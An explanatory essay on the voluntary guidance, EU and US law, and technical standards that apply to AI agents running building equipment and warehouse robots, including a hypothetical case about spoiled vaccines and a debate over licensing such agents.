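Few laws require a building operator to log an AI agent's commands or to practise taking over from it. The fullest official advice on such measures, all of it voluntary, is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with Australia's cyber security centre, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

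### The December 2025 guidance

The agencies group their advice under four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, how to develop it securely and what staff need to learn.
2. Consider whether AI suits the plant better than established, simpler tools, and what it means for data, vendors and existing equipment.
3. Set up governance and testing, with clear roles for managers, engineers, security staff and vendors.
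4. Build in oversight and failsafe measures.

The agencies hold that "humans are responsible for functional safety", whatever tools they use. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, partly because the models can invent plausible but false answers. The agencies also advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. Google's cooling system and BCOOLER fit this advice poorly because they sent commands every five minutes without anyone approving each one, although both gave up control automatically when they broke certain limits.

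Any process that AI helps to run should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. The owner should decide beforehand how bad the AI's output must be to trigger the change, and should add the AI's possible failures to existing emergency plans.

The agencies prefer that the plant push data out to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent access to the plant's network. This suits an agent that only gives advice, but an agent that sends setpoints also needs a way to deliver them. A small program on site could fetch proposed setpoints from an outside server every five minutes and check them before passing them on. No outside computer would then need to open a connection into the plant.

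The advice on vendor contracts is the most specific. An owner should ask the vendor to:

- describe every AI feature in the product and where its model runs
- list the software components inside it
- report any sign that the AI can give bad advice or take a wrong action
- accept limits on how it uses the site's data
- let the operator switch AI features off, and say whether the product works without constant internet access

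### How much fits an office or a warehouse

The guidance counts building management systems, fire controls and door access as operational technology, but the agencies wrote it for owners of critical infrastructure. *What ITU's New Trust Framework for Agentic AI Means for Building Automation*, a trade press article, claims that buildings are critical infrastructure. That is true of some hospitals and data centres, but hardly of an ordinary office.

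An office with one part-time facility manager cannot set up a governance group with a security chief and AI specialists, or hire people to attack its own systems. It can still use a few lines in a contract to ask for an off switch, a conventional fallback and prompt notice of faults. A large warehouse can also test new fleet software on spare robots in a closed aisle. It will need other sources of advice on physical protection, because the guidance leaves safety procedures to each sector and gives no stopping distances or rules for people near robots.

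### When the EU AI Act counts a system as high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding, but its strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems. Providers of these systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design for human oversight. A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its intended use.

To meet the product test, the AI must be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, such as those on lifts, pressure equipment and gas appliances, or a safety component of such a product. Those laws must also require an outside body to assess the product.

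*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of "safety component". AI used only for non-safety optimisation, automation or convenience does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) applies similar reasoning to home heating. An AI system that makes a gas burner more efficient is a safety component if a fault in it could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. A system that only adjusts heating schedules to the household's habits is not a safety component if its failure would cause only discomfort or higher bills. The Commission wrote this draft before the Omnibus became law. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) notes that the guidelines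 are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The Act's definition of a safety component covers components whose failure endangers property, but the Omnibus's test for optimisers refers only to health and safety. It is therefore unclear whether an energy optimiser that could ruin stock without hurting anyone would count as a safety component.

The Act also lists uses that make a system high-risk, including as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes this as a narrow category. A district heating network like the one in Lviv could fall within it, but a single office's boiler probably would not.

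The Act also lists AI used in employment to allocate tasks based on people's individual behaviour or to monitor their performance. A warehouse system that gives the fastest pickers more work could therefore be high-risk, even if it controls no machine. The table gives likely classifications, which depend on the details of each product.

| System | Likely status under the AI Act | Date the duties start |
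|---|---|---|
| Agent that adjusts office temperatures | Not high-risk if failure causes only discomfort or higher bills | None |
| Optimiser for a gas boiler's burner, where a fault could release carbon monoxide | High-risk | 2 August 2028 |
| AI that controls fire alarms in a critical cloud data centre | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that assigns picking tasks by each worker's speed | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
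| Palm scanner that staff knowingly use at a door | Outside the high-risk biometrics category | None |
| Person detection that keeps learning on a warehouse robot | High-risk, with duties set through machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |

The entry on palm scanners follows *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. The summary gives a door sensor as an example of identification in which the person knowingly takes part.

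The Omnibus postponed both deadlines to the dates in the table. They had been 2 August 2026 for listed uses and 2 August 2027 for products. It also exempts systems already on the market by the new deadlines until their design changes significantly, and one unit sold before the deadline covers later units of the same model. A vendor could sell one boiler controller in July 2028 and thousands of identical ones afterwards without meeting the new requirements. It is unclear whether nightly retraining would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

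### Machinery and self-learning safety functions

Warehouse robots are machinery, which the Omnibus removed from the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to this move in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of why. They fear that the transferred rules will be weaker, and point out that technical standards cannot create a protection missing from the law.

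Their concern about the content is reasonable, since nobody has seen the final requirements. I find the worry about a gap before August 2028 less convincing, because the postponed AI Act duties for products don't start until then either. The move creates a gap only if the Commission is late. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to the Commission's text and can extend that by two more, so the Commission should adopt it by early April 2028.

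Ståhl and Romani also write that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations. That is right about data quality and bias, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), as the Machinery Regulation is formally called, does have rules for safety functions that learn. They apply from 20 January 2027, a date corrected from 14 January, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company. The main ones are:

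- An outside body must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.
- The machine must stay within its defined task and the space it may move in.
- Neither learning nor an operator may change the safety settings in a way that could create a hazard.
- The machine must be able to record data on its safety decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year after collection.
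- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

A robot that adjusts its own person detector after delivery clearly falls under these rules. A detector that the maker trains once and then freezes is harder to classify, because the phrase "self-evolving behaviour" could exclude it. Even if it is excluded, the maker would still have to show that the robot is safe. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body, stresses that the regulation's essential safety requirements apply in full even though no standards on AI exist under it yet.

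A route planner or cooling optimiser that performs no safety function would generally not need this outside assessment. That gives makers another reason to keep the protective system separate from the AI.

### Product liability from 9 December 2026

The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation mainly set conditions for selling a product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for harm that a defective product causes, even if its maker was not careless. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still applies to older ones.

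The new directive treats software as a product, including AI that a customer uses over the internet. The maker can be liable for an update that causes harm or for failing to supply one needed for safety, as long as it controls the updates. Courts can consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when deciding whether it is defective.

An injured person often can't see how an AI system reached a decision. If the person's claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be right. The maker can contest these presumptions.

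Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, or damage to property or data. It excludes property used solely for professional purposes. A tenant could claim for furniture ruined by a burst coil, but the company upstairs would have to rely on a contract or another branch of law to claim for its servers.

### Rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on AI in buildings or warehouses, but workplace law applies no matter what controls the machines. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. An employer that knows robots keep cutting across a walkway would struggle to defend itself by saying an AI agent chose the route. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, but its lockout rule applies when workers service machines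 that could start unexpectedly.

Some states also limit the pace of warehouse work. California requires large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas, and bans quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. New York has a similar law. These rules apply whether a manager or an agent sets the quota.

Building codes regulate equipment more closely than the software that controls it. The International Building Code requires the controls of mechanical smoke-control systems to run an automatic weekly test and report anything abnormal. Codes on safe exit restrict what an access agent may do with locks. Many states and cities also inspect boilers and lifts.

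No state or city appears to have a rule written specifically for AI agents that run building equipment. According to Michaels, a graduate student who previously worked at a construction firm, New York City does not require inspections of AI control software in private buildings, and its buildings department, fire department and cybersecurity office have no joint body to review AI risks to physical equipment there.

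### Standards for safety functions and security

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety from the two main international standards bodies, classifies uses of AI by how much the AI can affect a safety function. A learned camera system that stops a robot is part of the safety function. A cooling optimiser is outside it, but bad setpoints from the optimiser could make a frost thermostat act more often. AI that engineers have completely separated from the safety function cannot affect it.

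The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough to assess the first. The second requires extra methods and evidence, and engineers have no adequate way to show that the third is safe. A short decision tree that an engineer can read line by line might be in the first class. A large neural network would be in the second or third.

TR 5469 describes methods but sets no requirements. Its planned successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is meant to add requirements, guidance and worked examples. This would be useful because CISA and its partners found that current AI standards mostly concern office computing.

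IEC 62443 is a family of standards on the security of industrial control systems. It has separate parts for owners, for integrators and maintenance companies, and for equipment makers. The owner divides the network into zones and controls the connections between them. The owner also gives each zone a target security level, from 1, which protects against accidental or casual misuse, to 4, which protects against skilled attackers with large resources. For example, an owner could set a higher level for the boiler controls than for the lobby display, and buy equipment that meets each level.

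A site with an AI agent could need both IEC 62443 and TR 5469. IEC 62443 can help keep an outsider from sending commands, but it does not show whether an authorised agent's command is sensible. TR 5469 concerns safety more than attackers.

Both are voluntary, like robot safety standards, unless a law or contract adopts them. Under EU law, a maker who follows some standards is also presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The maker may prove compliance another way, but this usually takes more work.

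Standards for identifying AI agents are at an earlier stage. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, set up a group to work on them in July 2026, and the group is due to meet first in Paris that November. A trade press article on the group suggests that it learn from the certificates that BACnet Secure Connect already uses to identify building devices. Such a certificate could identify the agent that changed a setpoint, but not the person who authorised the change.

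### An agent's setpoint ruins stored medicine

In a hypothetical case, an EU wholesaler keeps vaccines worth €400,000 in a cold room at 5 °C. At six on a Friday evening, when electricity is expensive, an agent raises the setpoint to 9 °C. The vaccines must stay between 2 and 8 °C, but the integrator who installed the agent had copied a permitted range of 2 to 12 °C from a vegetable store. The alarm uses the same range, so it does not sound. On Saturday morning, a pharmacist reads a separate temperature logger and finds that the room has been above 8 °C for 14 hours.

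The wholesaler holds the licence to distribute the stock, so it answers first to the medicines regulator. EU guidelines on medicine distribution require it to monitor storage temperatures, test its alarms, and show that a computerised system works reliably before using it. It must set the vaccines aside and find out from their makers whether any are still usable. The wholesaler keeps these duties even if it hires an AI vendor.

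| Party | Main duty | Records it would need | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner (the wholesaler) | Store the vaccines correctly and approve the agent for that room | Temperature logs, alarm tests, sensor calibrations and the approval | It told the integrator that the room held vegetables |
| Integrator | Enter the right limits and test the whole installation | The source of each limit, test results and the owner's signature | It copied the range without checking |
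| AI vendor | Supply a suitable agent, with warnings about its limits | Model versions, inputs, proposed commands and known faults | An update had widened the permitted range |
| Equipment maker | Supply a controller that works as its manual describes | Commands received, software version and factory settings | The controller ignored a correctly set 8 °C limit |

On the facts given, the integrator made the most direct mistake. The owner shares responsibility if it never tested the alarm at 8 °C, and the vendor might share it if the agent had data showing that the room held vaccines. The equipment maker has a good defence, since its controller did what the settings allowed. The parties need good records and synchronised clocks, or they may be unable to tell whether an update came before or after the bad command.

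The AI Act would probably add little, because the agent's purpose is to save energy. Even if its failure could endanger patients, the cold room would also have to need outside assessment under one of the listed laws for the Act to add more. A refrigeration unit may need that assessment because its pipes could burst, but that risk is different from the danger to patients. The Product Liability Directive does not cover the wholesaler's loss, because the wholesaler is a company and the vaccines are professional property.

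The contracts therefore largely determine who pays. Suppose the integrator charges €30,000 a year and its contract limits liability to one year's fee. The wholesaler could then recover at most €30,000 of its €400,000 loss from the integrator and would need insurance or another claim for the rest. It should check the liability limit and its own insurance before the agent takes control.

A patient who fell ill after receiving one of the spoiled vaccines could, as an individual, bring a claim under the directive against the AI vendor, but would still have to link the illness to a defect in the vendor's product. The vendor might reply that its agent stayed within the limits it was given. A claim against the integrator or the wholesaler would more likely rest on national negligence law.

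Records may be deleted before anyone files such a claim. The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, and EU medicine wholesalers keep their records for at least five years. An injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is liable. The maker can remain liable for ten years after the product goes on sale, or longer for some hidden injuries. For equipment that protects medicine, it would be prudent to keep command logs for at least as long as the temperature records.

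In the United States, the wholesaler would also have to store the vaccines properly and document their temperature. It might find it easier to claim for the stock in states that let a business sue when a defective product damages its other property. But US courts have not agreed on whether software by itself counts as a product.

### Licensing and retesting, or existing codes and contracts

Michaels wants New York to treat AI that controls access, safety or core building functions as regulated equipment. An owner would need a permit and an independent review before anyone moved in, then a retest every year or two. Inspectors would check what happens when the cloud fails or a sensor gives a false reading, and would compare the live system with its documents and decision logs. Her best argument is that software can change after an inspection. For example, an update might slow the fans months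 later without anyone touching them.

The one real incident she cites gives her proposal little support. In 2023, a ransomware attack forced the building-controls company Johnson Controls to shut down much of its office computing. The attack hit the company's conventional systems and involved no failure of an AI agent, so retesting the AI in its customers' buildings would not have prevented it.

Opponents of extra rules mainly object to duplicating existing protections. During the Omnibus negotiations, the European Parliament argued that machinery, medical devices and similar products were already heavily regulated, according to Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*. Parliament wanted to exempt all these sectors from the AI Act, but the final law moved only machinery. An owner could make the same argument about a building whose boiler, lifts and fire alarms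 are already inspected. If these systems stay independent of the agent, they limit the harm its worst decisions can cause.

Contracts can settle losses between companies if the limits on liability are realistic, but hospital patients, tenants and warehouse workers have no part in negotiating the contract with the AI vendor. Existing inspections can also miss a new way around a safeguard. For example, a boiler inspector may confirm that the safety cut-out works without learning that an agent can change its threshold over the network.

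Retesting the AI model every year would be a poor use of inspectors' time. A model that retrains every night has 365 versions a year, and an annual test covers only one. Inspectors could learn more by testing the parts that should stay the same, such as the agent's permissions, the fixed limits, the fallback controller and the wiring of the cut-outs. They could cut the agent's connection, send a forbidden command and watch how the equipment responds.

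A permit makes sense where an agent can affect smoke fans, boilers, door locks, medicine stores or areas where people work near robots. For an office thermostat with a range of two degrees, a permit would cost more than it was worth. The public record holds too few harms from AI agents in buildings to make a strong case for wider licensing, but that record depends on owners choosing to publish. US employers must report workplace deaths and hospital admissions to OSHA, but the injury forms have no field for whether an AI agent issued the command. Adding one, and requiring owners to report serious near misses, would cost far less than licensing and would show whether more regulation is needed.
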